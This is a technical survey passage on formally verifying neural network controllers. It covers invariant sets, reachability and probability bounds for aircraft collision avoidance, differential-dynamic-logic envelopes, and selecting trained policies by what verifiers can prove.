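This condition covers only one step, but it applies again after each step, so a state that starts in S stays in S. The interval (−1, 3) is forward invariant with the second plant but not with the first. The smaller interval [−0.5, 2.5], certified in the first section, is not forward invariant even with the second plant, which moves 2.5 to 2.75. A guarantee for all time requires a forward invariant set that meets the specification everywhere.

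Control engineers also use a weaker notion, control invariance, which requires only that every state in the set have at least one permitted action that keeps the state inside. The interval (−1, 3) is control invariant for the first plant, because a controller that always moved the state half the remaining distance to 3 would keep it inside. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) computes such sets for plants modelled by ReLU networks, and the guarantee does not depend on a particular controller.

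### From a bound on the action to an invariant set

For a plant that is close to linear, an ordinary network certificate can be enough to find an invariant set. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, combined the two kinds of proof. A simple case shows the principle. Let the plant be

x(t + 1) = 0.5·x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

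where w is a disturbance of size at most 0.1. Suppose a verifier proves that |u| ≤ 0.4 whenever |x| ≤ 1. Then the next state has size at most 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so [−1, 1] is forward invariant, even if an adversary chooses a new disturbance at every step for ever. The general theorem treats plants with several state variables and allows for a bounded error in the plant model.

Older methods from robust control describe the network by a single number, the most its output can grow per unit of input. Wang and colleagues report a result five times better than those methods give for a cart that balances a pole. They also built an attack that found weaknesses exhaustive random simulation had missed. However, the theorem in its basic form uses only the size of the action and ignores its direction, so it gives no stronger guarantee for a network that always pushes the state back to the centre than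 for one that always pushes it outwards.

### Following cells through an encounter

Collision avoidance needs a different approach, because the network chooses from a short list of advisories and small changes in the input can switch one advisory for another. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University developed a method for such controllers in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019). It has four steps:

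1. Divide the input space into small cells.
2. Use a verifier to find every advisory that the network can give somewhere in each cell.
3. For each cell and each of its possible advisories, compute a region that contains every possible next state, and mark all cells that overlap with this region as reachable.
4. Repeat the third step until the encounter ends. If no reachable cell then overlaps with the collision region, no collision is possible.

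The third step makes the method sound but pessimistic. It treats a whole cell as reachable even when the system can enter only one corner of it, and it assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. These errors accumulate from step to step.

One of their examples was VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions by telling a pilot to climb or descend. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

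*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) applied the method to encounters in the horizontal plane. The analysis began 80 seconds before the critical moment, with every cell reachable, and proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart. That is about twice the required distance, but a slight increase in one parameter of the analysis was enough to produce a near mid-air collision. Networks trained to alert pilots more readily kept a safer distance but issued more alerts. When both aircraft flew at the same speed, the method could not prove safety, because the proof had to cover every manoeuvre the intruder might make, and an intruder that can manoeuvre as well as the aircraft it is chasing can force a collision.

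Bak and Tran's closed-loop analysis showed that aircraft following the original ACAS Xu prototype networks can collide. They started from collisions and worked backwards to the encounters that could lead to them. They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, which left a finite number of cases to check. Whenever they failed to prove safety, they refined the grid, until they found encounters in which the aircraft also collide without rounding. This result is consistent with the Reluplex proofs about these networks, because those proofs concerned only single advisories.

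### Bounding the probability of a collision

A reachability analysis gives the same answer for a collision that needs a freak sequence of manoeuvres as for one that happens every day. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore kept the cells but replaced the question "can it happen?" with an upper bound on how likely it is. (The first author is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

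Their model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. For a cell c, let A(c) be the set of advisories that the verifier found possible there. An advisory a has several possible outcomes, each with a known probability pᵢ, and Cᵢ(c, a) is the set of cells that outcome i can reach. The bound on the collision probability is

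P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ(c, a) of P(c′),

with P(c) = 1 for every cell that overlaps with the collision region. Both maximums assume the worst: the network picks the most dangerous advisory possible in the cell, and each outcome leads to the most dangerous cell it can reach.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent on slippery ground that must avoid a pit. When told to go up, it does so with probability 0.7 and slips in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Suppose the worst cell it can reach by going up has a bound of 0.02, and the worst cells in the other directions have bounds of 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Going up then has a bound of 0.7·0.02 + 0.1·(0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.034. If the verifier finds that the network may also choose left from this cell, and going left has a bound of 0.2, the cell is assigned the larger of the two bounds,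 0.2.

The team applied this method to VerticalCAS, which uses nine neural networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Its inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft and the time until they lose horizontal separation. In the model, the intruder accelerates up, accelerates down or holds its vertical speed with equal probability. The pilot responds to each advisory one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time.

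Cells should be small where the advisory changes and can be large elsewhere. The algorithm starts with one cell for the whole input space and splits any cell in which the verifier finds more than one advisory, down to a minimum size. Before each call to the verifier, the algorithm evaluates the network at the corners of the cell. If the advisories at the corners differ, it splits the cell without calling the verifier, and only along the dimensions where they differ. The algorithm took 11 minutes for the full problem, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

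In a test with the intruder always descending at 90 feet per second, these cells alone gave a useless bound of 1 on the collision probability. So the algorithm had to split more cells while computing the probabilities, wherever the cells that a single outcome could reach had very different bounds.

| Cells split during the computation | Number of cells | Bound, 40 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 1.0 |
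| Where reachable cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| Where reachable cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| Also where advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 0.0268 |

The network was the same in every row, so the bound fell from 1 to 0.0268 only because the cells were smaller.

The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. For two aircraft in level flight, the guaranteed upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision 40 seconds ahead was 0.0473. For the worst start, in which both aircraft were descending fast and the intruder was about 660 feet below, it was 0.0605. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and it assumes a pessimistic model of the pilot. The lookup table that the networks imitate had similar probabilities under the same model, as did 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points.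 Much of the remaining risk therefore seems to come from the assumed behavior of the aircraft. The analysis also exposed a programming error in the way the team had generated the networks.

### Safety for a limited number of steps

Both cell methods follow an encounter for 40 or 80 seconds, which is long enough because the encounter is over by then. Car following has no such end point, but time-bounded reachability proves safety only up to a chosen number of steps K. For each step up to K, it computes a set that contains every state the system can reach at that step and checks that the set contains no unsafe states.

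A proof of this kind can pass a system that will eventually fail. The first plant above, started at −1 + 3⁻⁵⁰, passes a check of 50 steps but reaches 3 at step 52. A proof can also fail on a safe system. The second plant, started in [0, 1], is safe for ever, but the proof fails if it bounds the state and the action separately at each step. After one step the state lies in [1, 2], which is exact. The action there lies between 1 and 2, so the computed bounds on the next state are 1 + 0.5 and 2 + 1. That interval contains 3, a violation, although the true range is [2, 2.5]. Splitting the starts into two halves gets the proof through the second step, but it fails at the third.

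Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, reduced this looseness by training controllers that are easier to verify. They modelled the plant as a ReLU network, so K steps of the closed loop form one deep network of K alternating copies of the controller and the plant. α,β-CROWN can bound this network's output.

Training proceeds in phases. Phase k aims for a proof that the system is safe at step k, and it adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective wherever the verifier's bounds overlap with the unsafe set. If the system must avoid positions between a and b, and the verifier bounds its position between l and u, the penalty is

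max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0),

which is positive exactly when the two intervals overlap. Improving step k can spoil an earlier step, so the algorithm stores the starting regions that came close to a violation in earlier phases and continues to train on them. To save memory, it cuts long horizons into segments and uses the bounds at the end of one segment as the input to the next. If some starting regions remain unproved at the end, it groups them by the type of violation and trains a separate controller for each group. In use, the starting state determines which controller runs.

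Wu and colleagues compared their method with five others for safe reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. The last two columns of the table give the largest number of steps for which a proof covers every starting state.

| Task | State variables | Controllers needed | Steps proved | Steps proved, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its lane | 3 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
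| Car avoiding moving obstacles | 4 | 2 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 4 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 2 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in space, fixed obstacles | 12 | not stated | 15 | 4 |

The gap arises partly because a proof is required for every start. In the lane-keeping task, the best of the other methods had proofs over all 80 steps for 99.8 per cent of the starting regions. The new controller had them for all the regions but earned a much lower reward, 214 compared with 383. Its advantage is clearer for the drone in space, where four of the five other methods had no 15-step proof for any starting region.

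The proofs cover the first 15, 50 or 80 steps of a 500-step episode, or between 3 and 16 per cent of it. For the rest, Wu and colleagues tested ten million random starts in each task and found no violation, which supports an estimated region but does not certify it. They concede that their guarantee is clearly weaker than forward invariance but defend it as more practical, because proofs of invariance had rarely worked beyond the simplest systems. Work on longer and tighter proofs of this kind continues in *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies branch and bound to nonlinear plants, again for a fixed number of time steps.

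### Turning a safe envelope into a specification

Proving that a system stays safe indefinitely requires an invariant set, and engineers already know one for many machines. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses that knowledge in a method called VerSAILLE. The method first proves that a broad class of control decisions is safe for the plant, then that the network's outputs always fall within that class. The second proof concerns only the network, so an ordinary verifier can carry out most of it.

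The running example is a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. The gap between them is p, and it closes at speed v. The following car can brake at up to B and accelerate at up to A, and its controller updates its command at least once every T seconds. The gap must never reach zero.

**The envelope.** Under full braking, the gap shrinks by a further v²/(2B) before it stops closing. The car can therefore still avoid a crash as long as

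p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B).

This condition will serve as the invariant. A control envelope is a set of rules that says which actions are permitted in each state without choosing between them. Here the envelope always permits full braking. It permits holding the speed only if the car could still brake in time at the next decision, T seconds later:

p − T·v > v²/(2B).

The envelope permits any other acceleration if it meets a similar condition and a second one that rules out a crash between decisions. In the experiments, A and B were both 100 and T was 0.1. At a closing speed of 100, the car needs a gap of 50 to brake. With a gap of 58, the car is still safe, but the envelope forbids holding the speed because that would reduce the gap to 48 by the next decision. With a gap of 62, the envelope permits holding the speed.

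**The proof about the plant.** Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. In this language the safety claim has the form

start → [(control; plant)*] p > 0.

The star stands for any number of repetitions and the square brackets for "after every possible run". The formula means that if the starting condition holds, the gap is positive after any number of rounds of deciding and driving. The proof shows that the starting condition implies the invariant, that one round preserves the invariant, and that the invariant implies p > 0. This is again forward invariance, but for every controller that follows the rules. A person constructs the proof with KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for this logic, which can reason about differential equations even when their solutions have no formula.

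**The specification for the network.** A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that is true exactly when an action is permitted in a given state. The specification is then:

for every state in the invariant, the network's action satisfies the formula.

This specification differs from those in the previous sections because the acceptable outputs vary continuously with the input. How hard the network has to brake depends on the gap and the speed.

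**The proof about the network.** If a verifier finds no violation, the closed loop is safe for all time. When the state satisfies the invariant, the network chooses an action that the envelope permits, and the first proof showed that every permitted action preserves the invariant. The same reasoning applies to each later decision. If the network is retrained, only the proof about the network must be redone, since the plant has not changed.

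Standard verifiers could not handle the last step directly, because they accept only linear conditions and the invariant contains v². Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Mosaic that encloses each curved boundary between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to a verifier. Some of the violations the verifier reports exist only because of this approximation. To filter them out, Mosaic finds the region around each violation in which the same neurons stay active. The network is linear there, so an exact solver for polynomial conditions needs only as many variables as the network has inputs. This filtering makes the method complete as well as sound. Mosaic also groups the cases of complicated specifications. It produced 19,000 cases for one aircraft network, where simple rewriting could have produced 39 trillion.

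### What the envelopes revealed

For the following car, the team trained a network with four layers of 64 neurons. In about 3 per cent of the input space, the network chose actions outside the envelope, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. The team retrained it, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, violations remained only at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could serve as a fallback controller.

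Verifying the retrained network outside that corner took 124 seconds. Teuber and colleagues also tried four time-bounded tools on 0.009 per cent of the same states. Only one proved anything, and it needed 711 seconds to guarantee safety for a tenth of a second. The comparison excludes the work of finding the envelope and proving it safe, which is needed once for each plant. They then tried to prove invariance with a time-bounded tool by replacing the curved boundary with straight pieces. With one choice of settings, the tool reported that the original network was safe, although it was known to crash, because the approximation had cut away the states near the edge of the invariant, where most of the unsafe actions occur.

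A second case study concerned an airship that avoids obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the controller flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. Verification nevertheless found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions cause a crash only in particular sequences of gusts, which the simulation's random wind almost never produced.

The largest case study used collision avoidance networks similar to those that Katz and colleagues had analysed, but with six layers of 45 neurons. These networks give vertical advisories, whereas the 45 ACAS Xu networks advise turns. The team took the envelope from rules that other researchers had proved safe in differential dynamic logic. They assumed that the intruder was in level flight and that the conflict was between 6 and 40 seconds away. The results depend on the previous advisory because each one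 has its own network.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with violations | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
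| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one of the violations, the network's advisory changes from a climb to a descent six seconds before a near mid-air collision that a different advisory would have avoided. The number of regions does not give the violation rate.

The two "safe" results exclude the "clear of conflict" advisory, so they do not cover cases where a network should issue an alert but does not. Both networks also have violations when the intruder climbs or descends. The system switches networks as its advisories change, so an aircraft that starts with a safe network can be using an unsafe one a second later.

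A network can also violate the envelope and still be safe if the envelope is stricter than necessary, just as a reported violation in DeepSafe could be correct behavior. Teuber and colleagues therefore back up their verdicts on the aircraft networks with concrete trajectories that end in near mid-air collisions.

Researchers have since taken the method to other systems. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved an envelope for a car on a single motorway lane, with changing reaction times and braking forces. They found that the simulator supplied for training did not match the written specification. They tried to repair the mismatch but still found numerous violations, which they took as a sign of faults in the training environment. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes the method as particularly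 relevant to its problem.

Teuber and colleagues verified networks of up to 270 neurons, while comparable work on proving safety without a time limit had stopped at 30. They say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of trained controllers that stay safe indefinitely, rather than network size.

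## Choosing among trained models by what can be proved, 2021 to 2026

Developers who train a controller usually end up with many networks. Training uses random starting weights and other random choices, so each seed gives a different network, and developers often save each one at several stages. They normally pick the network with the best test score. When many networks score about the same, developers can check each with a verifier and keep the one with the fewest or smallest violations.

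### Why equal scores hide different networks

A test score depends only on the inputs that occur in the tests. Training shapes the network's outputs on the states visited during training, and elsewhere the outputs depend largely on the starting weights. The small network from the first section is an extreme case, because the versions with and without its narrow spike will usually get the same score on random tests.

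In reinforcement learning, the reward itself can also favor rare failures. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained a small wheeled robot to reach a target without a map. At each step t the robot earned

3·(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.001,

where dₜ is its distance from the target. It also earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 for a collision. A crash one unit of distance short of the target therefore costs about 5: the penalty of 1, the missed bonus of 1 and the missed 3 for the remaining distance. If this happens once in 1,000 runs, it costs 0.005 per run on average, as much as five extra steps. A shortcut that saves six steps in every run is then worth the occasional crash.

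In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021) similarly found that their controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, became less safe overall late in training while their success rates stayed high. They attribute this to the controllers learning shorter paths and taking more dangerous actions to maximise the reward.

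### From yes or no to a rate

Broad common-sense rules, such as "if there is an obstacle close to the left, never turn left", suit this kind of comparison because they apply to many situations and need little prior knowledge of the task. But almost every network breaks such a rule somewhere, so a verifier that returns only yes or no rejects nearly all candidates and cannot show which is best. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli proposed measuring the violation rate instead. Their tool, ProVe, estimates it by splitting the domain into ever smaller boxes.

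They tested the measure on a version of the aircraft collision avoidance task with two rules: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, or right when one is close on the right. From many trained networks, they picked six that had reached the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. They then compared each network's advisories with the correct ones in a dataset of dangerous encounters to estimate how often it would cause a collision.

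| Violation rate, per cent | Estimated collisions, per cent |
|---|---|
| about 50 | 14.21 |
| about 40 | 9.34 |
| about 30 | 8.22 |
| about 20 | 5.04 |
| about 10 | 3.71 |
| about 5 | 0.72 |

Reward alone could not have distinguished these networks, although the worst had about twenty times as many estimated collisions as the best. A network that met all 15 of the usual, much more detailed ACAS Xu properties scored 0.56 per cent, only slightly better than the best of the six. The agreement between the two columns is partly to be expected, because both measure wrong turns in dangerous encounters. The six networks were also chosen to cover a wide range, so the agreement does not show that a small difference, such as one between 5 and 6 per cent, is meaningful.

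### Filtering 780 policies for one robot

Amir and colleagues used verification to choose among trained policies. Their robot, a Turtlebot 3, has seven distance sensors spaced 30 degrees apart. The network receives the seven readings and the distance and direction of the target, and chooses whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The team used three training algorithms: DDQN, which learns the value of each action; Reinforce, which adjusts the policy directly; and PPO, which combines the two approaches and limits how much the policy changes at each update. They trained with 52 seeds per algorithm and saved five stages of training per seed, giving 260 policies per algorithm and 780 in all. Every policy had succeeded in at least 96 per cent of its training runs.

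The verifier Marabou checked six properties of each policy. Three concern a single decision and forbid the robot from moving forward into an obstacle that is straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right if it could turn away instead. The other three rule out endless turning on the spot, whether alternating left and right, always left, or always right.

The turning properties concern the closed loop, but checking them requires no map of the room. The robot turns 30 degrees at a time, which is also the angle between neighbouring sensors, so each turn shifts six of the seven readings by one place and replaces the other with a new one. A left turn followed by a right turn brings back the original readings, so a deterministic policy that makes these two turns once will repeat them for ever. Two linked copies of the network are enough to check for this repetition. Checking for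 a full circle takes twelve copies, with 384 hidden neurons in total.

| Policies that | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| started the selection | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| passed all three collision properties | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| passed the alternating-turn property | 0 | 115 | 45 |
| passed all six properties | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only two of the 780 policies remained. Amir and colleagues ran some of the rejected ones on a real robot and confirmed that they were flawed. They also tried a filter that needs less computation, which searches for violations by following the network's gradient. It found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou had found, so selecting policies with it would have let through some with known faults.

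More training did not reliably remove the faults. Policies that had one of the two full-circle properties at one stage lost it at a later stage 21 times with DDQN, ten times with Reinforce and once with PPO. For the less stable algorithms, it can therefore be useful to verify the saved stages as well as the final network.

### When no candidate passes

In a later experiment, even the best candidates failed. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks, all with PPO and the same network design, so that only the seed differed. In the simpler task, Particle World, the agent crosses a two-dimensional arena. Its eight inputs are the distances to the nearest obstacle in four directions, its own position and the target's position. The network scores the four directions, and the agent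 moves in the highest-scoring direction by 0.055 times its score. A violation is an input for which this step is longer than the distance to the obstacle in that direction.

The five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found violations in all five. Corsi and colleagues later measured the effect of a shield and recorded how often the agents collided without one.

| Seed | Success rate, per cent | Collisions without a shield, per cent |
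|---|---|---|
| 66 | 97.3 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 95.6 | 0.33 |
| 251 | 95.3 | 0.41 |
| 258 | 94.2 | 0.62 |
| 239 | 91.3 | 0.27 |

The earlier collision-free record was weak evidence of safety, because an agent that collides in 0.62 per cent of trials still has a 54 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision. The success rates do not reliably predict the collision rates either, since the agent with the lowest success rate had the second-lowest collision rate.

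Corsi and colleagues report that they found no agent that was safe on the whole domain among hundreds with near-perfect test results. Requiring a complete proof would leave them with no controller. Developers can instead rank the candidates by how much of the domain is safe and use another method, such as a shield, where the chosen network fails.

### Racing the candidates

Verifying every candidate in full is expensive, and much of the effort goes into networks that have no chance of winning. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024), in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, showed how to drop these early. Their networks classify images, and their specification is local robustness: no change of up to ε in each pixel may alter the network's answer. A network's score is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier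 proves this property. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, describes the race in detail:

1. For each network and each image, compute Δ, the difference between the network's highest and second-highest outputs. Sort each network's images by Δ, smallest first.
2. Run the verifier on the next image in each remaining network's list.
3. Give a network one point for each proof of robustness, and keep only the networks with the most points.
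4. Repeat the second and third steps until the lists end. If several networks remain, choose one at random.

A small Δ means that the network nearly gave a different answer, so a small change to the image is more likely to alter its answer. The sorting therefore puts each network's likely failures first.

The sorting matters because a network drops out as soon as it falls one point behind. Suppose that network P is robust on 90 of 100 images and network Q on 60, and that their failures are independent. If both receive the images in the same random order, the first image on which they differ decides the race. Q wins with probability 0.1·0.6/(0.1·0.6 + 0.9·0.4), or one in seven. With perfect sorting, the better network always wins. P's ten failures come first in its list and Q's forty come first in Q's, so neither scores in the first ten rounds. In round eleven P scores its first point and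 Q drops out.

In practice Δ predicts failures only roughly, but it was good enough in both of König's tests.

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 31 | 27 |
| Images per network | 100 | 100 |
| Full verification, hours | 1,380.93 | 558.44 |
| Race with sorting, hours | 12.83 | 13.18 |
| Time saved | 108-fold | 42-fold |

The race selected the most robust network in both cases. Without sorting, it always selected a less robust one on the photographs. König also tested F-Race, an established method that drops a candidate only when the evidence against it is statistically significant, and found it slower.

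The number of skipped verifier runs explains only part of the savings. The winner must still be tested on all 100 images, so a race between 31 networks can reduce the number of runs by at most a factor of 31. The rest of the saving must come from skipping longer runs, since the losing networks' runs took longer on average and a single run could last up to an hour. The race was also easier because 12 of the 31 digit networks and 15 of the 27 photograph networks were not robust on any image, so they could be dropped as soon as another network was proved robust on one. A race between 250 agents that differ only in their seed would probably be much closer.

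### How much depends on the seed

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much such networks differ. They trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. The networks in each group differed only in their random seed, and training stopped once accuracy reached a fixed threshold. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

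The accuracy of the digit networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the share of images proved robust had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, about 500 times as large. For the Mars networks, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the share proved robust.

Le and Cao tested whether a random seed that gives good results on some images also does so on others. They split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the networks' results on each. A correlation of 1 would mean that the results on one half perfectly predict those on the other.

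| Images | ε | Mean share proved, per cent | Standard deviation across seeds, points | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The ranking of the digit networks is stable, but the ranking of the Mars networks is much less so. It is unclear how much less, because with only ten networks a measured correlation of 0.311 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. The Mars networks also differ less from each other, so chance differences between two sets of 50 images can easily reorder them.

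Le and Cao conclude that developers should not simply keep the seed with the most proofs. They argue that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after the final test, and that the advantage may disappear on new images. The objection is sound for image classifiers, where 100 images are used to represent all the images the network will ever see. It is weaker for a controller with only a few inputs, because the verifier can cover the whole domain, leaving no unseen inputs on which the advantage could disappear. Such a proof is just as valid if the developers tried 779 other networks first, so the two policies that remained after the robot selection have the six properties even if their seeds were lucky.

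Luck matters more when researchers compare training methods. Le and Cao looked at 11 papers that report gains in proved robustness of 2 to 10 percentage points. None gives a confidence interval, and all the gains are smaller than the largest standard deviation across seeds in either experiment. A developer who repeats the better method with a single new seed may well get a worse network.

### Does the larger certified region win?

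Ranking networks by violation rate, or by the volume of their certified regions, treats every part of the domain as equally important, which can mislead. Suppose that a system spends 90 per cent of its operating time in a tenth of the domain and the remaining time in the rest, spread evenly within each part. Model A is certified on half of the busy tenth and all of the rest. Model B is certified on the whole busy tenth and seven ninths of the rest. Model A has the larger certified volume, 95 per cent of the domain against 80 per cent, but its certified region covers only 55 per cent of the operating time, against about 98 per cent for Model B.

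| | Certified volume | Certified share of operating time |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 + 90 = 95 per cent | 45 + 10 = 55 per cent |
| Model B | 10 + 70 = 80 per cent | 90 + 7.8 = 97.8 per cent |

A is clearly better by volume. But if a fallback controller takes over wherever there is no proof, it runs 45 per cent of the time with A and about 2 per cent with B.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli call the violation rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. They support this with 10,000 episodes of CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, where the system rarely visited the states with violations. The finding does not hold in general. In the invented case, if every input without a proof is a violation, A has a violation rate of 5 per cent but breaks the specification 45 per cent of the time. Corsi and colleagues also caution that the size of the unsafe regions need not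 match how often a shield has to step in.

Particle World is an even more extreme case. The agents trained on five maps. If the obstacles in a map do not move, the agent's position determines all four distances, so only four of the eight inputs can vary freely, namely the coordinates of the agent and the target. The inputs that can occur on these five maps therefore have no volume in the eight-dimensional domain. In principle, an agent could have a violation rate barely above zero and still crash on every map, or violate the specification on nearly the whole domain and never crash. The violation rate is informative only if the agent may have to work on maps that nobody has seen yet.

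Operating time would be a poor measure on its own, too. An aircraft spends nearly all its time far from any other aircraft, so a collision avoidance network proved safe only when no other aircraft is nearby would score close to 100 per cent. Volume also gives too little weight to encounters, since the region of the head-on property φ₃ is only a tiny part of the ACAS Xu domain. Each network steers the machine into different states, so developers have to run every candidate to measure operating time, and a new environment can change the result.

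A reasonable procedure is to list the situations in which a mistake would be dangerous and reject every model that is not proved safe in all of them. Designers can then rank the remaining models by the percentage of operating time spent inside the certified region, which predicts how often the fallback controller will run. The percentage of the input space's volume that is certified is most useful when nobody knows yet where the machine will operate. Safety for all time also requires the certified region to contain a forward invariant set, and neither percentage shows whether it does.

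### The controller that does nothing

A model can satisfy safety properties without doing its task. A robot that always turns left never drives into an obstacle, so it passes all three collision properties. Similarly, a network that always outputs "clear of conflict" never tells the aircraft to turn towards an intruder, so its violation rate under the two aircraft rules is zero. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli found that their agents seemed surprisingly safe early in training because they had not yet learned the task and tended to stay still or circle the same point.

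The simplest remedy, used in all the selections of robots and aircraft networks above, is to verify only models that already perform well. The specification can also require useful behavior. For example, the robot that always turns left fails the property against endless left turns. Some of the ten ACAS Xu properties of 2017 forbid "clear of conflict" near an intruder and others require it when the intruder is far away, so a network that always gives the same advisory cannot satisfy them all.

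Amir and colleagues also measured how cautious each policy was. They searched between 0.18 and 1 metre, to the nearest centimetre, for the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which the robot would still move forward. They call the inverse of this distance the policy's bravery. Of the two policies that had passed all six properties, one needed twice as much space as the other. The braver policy can take shorter routes and reach targets close to obstacles.

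### Rankings that change with the measure

PPO produced the safest policies by the collision properties, but 82 per cent of them could get stuck turning left and right, compared with 56 per cent of the Reinforce policies. Which algorithm looks better depends on which fault matters more, and this is a reason to report each property separately and decide beforehand which properties a model must have. The encoding also matters, because in both robot studies the teams typically counted a wrong action as a violation only if it beat the alternatives by a certain margin.

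Changing the unit of an input does not affect the share of the domain's volume that violations fill, but changing to a nonlinear scale does. If violations fill the distances from 1 to 10 metres in a domain from 1 to 100 metres, they take up 9 per cent of the domain, but 50 per cent if the network receives the logarithm of the distance.

Robustness scores depend on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. For an input at (0, 0), suppose one network changes its answer where x₁ ≥ 1 and another where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8. If the norm is the largest change in any single input, as in Le and Cao's experiments, the first network tolerates changes of up to 1 and the second only up to 0.9. If the norm is the straight-line distance, the first still tolerates 1 but the second tolerates 1.27, so the second scores higher. The choice of norm is less arbitrary for a controller than for an image classifier,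 because engineers often know the largest error of each sensor and can use those errors to set the sides of a box around the input.

Scores also depend on ε, the size of the permitted change. The mean score of Le and Cao's digit networks fell from 82 to 22 per cent as ε rose from 0.006 to 0.008. Bosman, Berger and colleagues avoid choosing a single ε by describing a network by its robustness distribution, which records the critical ε at which the network stops being robust for each input. If one network's distribution is better at every ε, that network ranks higher whichever ε is chosen.

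The race and the seed study both count a question as failed if the verifier runs out of time, so a safe network can lose because it is hard to verify. This is fair for a developer who wants to rely on the certified region, because a controller can use only what someone has proved, but it can rank a less safe network above a safer one.

In the robot experiment, 9.6 per cent of all questions were still undecided at the 12-hour limit. All of these concerned full circles, and they made up 29 per cent of the questions about full circles. Amir and colleagues left the undecided questions out when they compared the algorithms. The last column below gives the range in which the true share must lie, however those questions would turn out.

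| Algorithm | Violations among 520 questions | Undecided | Reported share, per cent | Possible share, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 112 | 270 | 44.8 | 21.5 to 73.5 |
| Reinforce | 125 | 113 | 30.7 | 24.0 to 45.8 |
| PPO | 56 | 68 | 12.4 | 10.8 to 23.8 |

The proofs show that PPO did better than Reinforce, though only just. They do not show whether DDQN was the worst of the three, because its range overlaps with both others. The time limit did not affect the main result of the selection, since the verifier found at least one violation in each of the 778 rejected policies.

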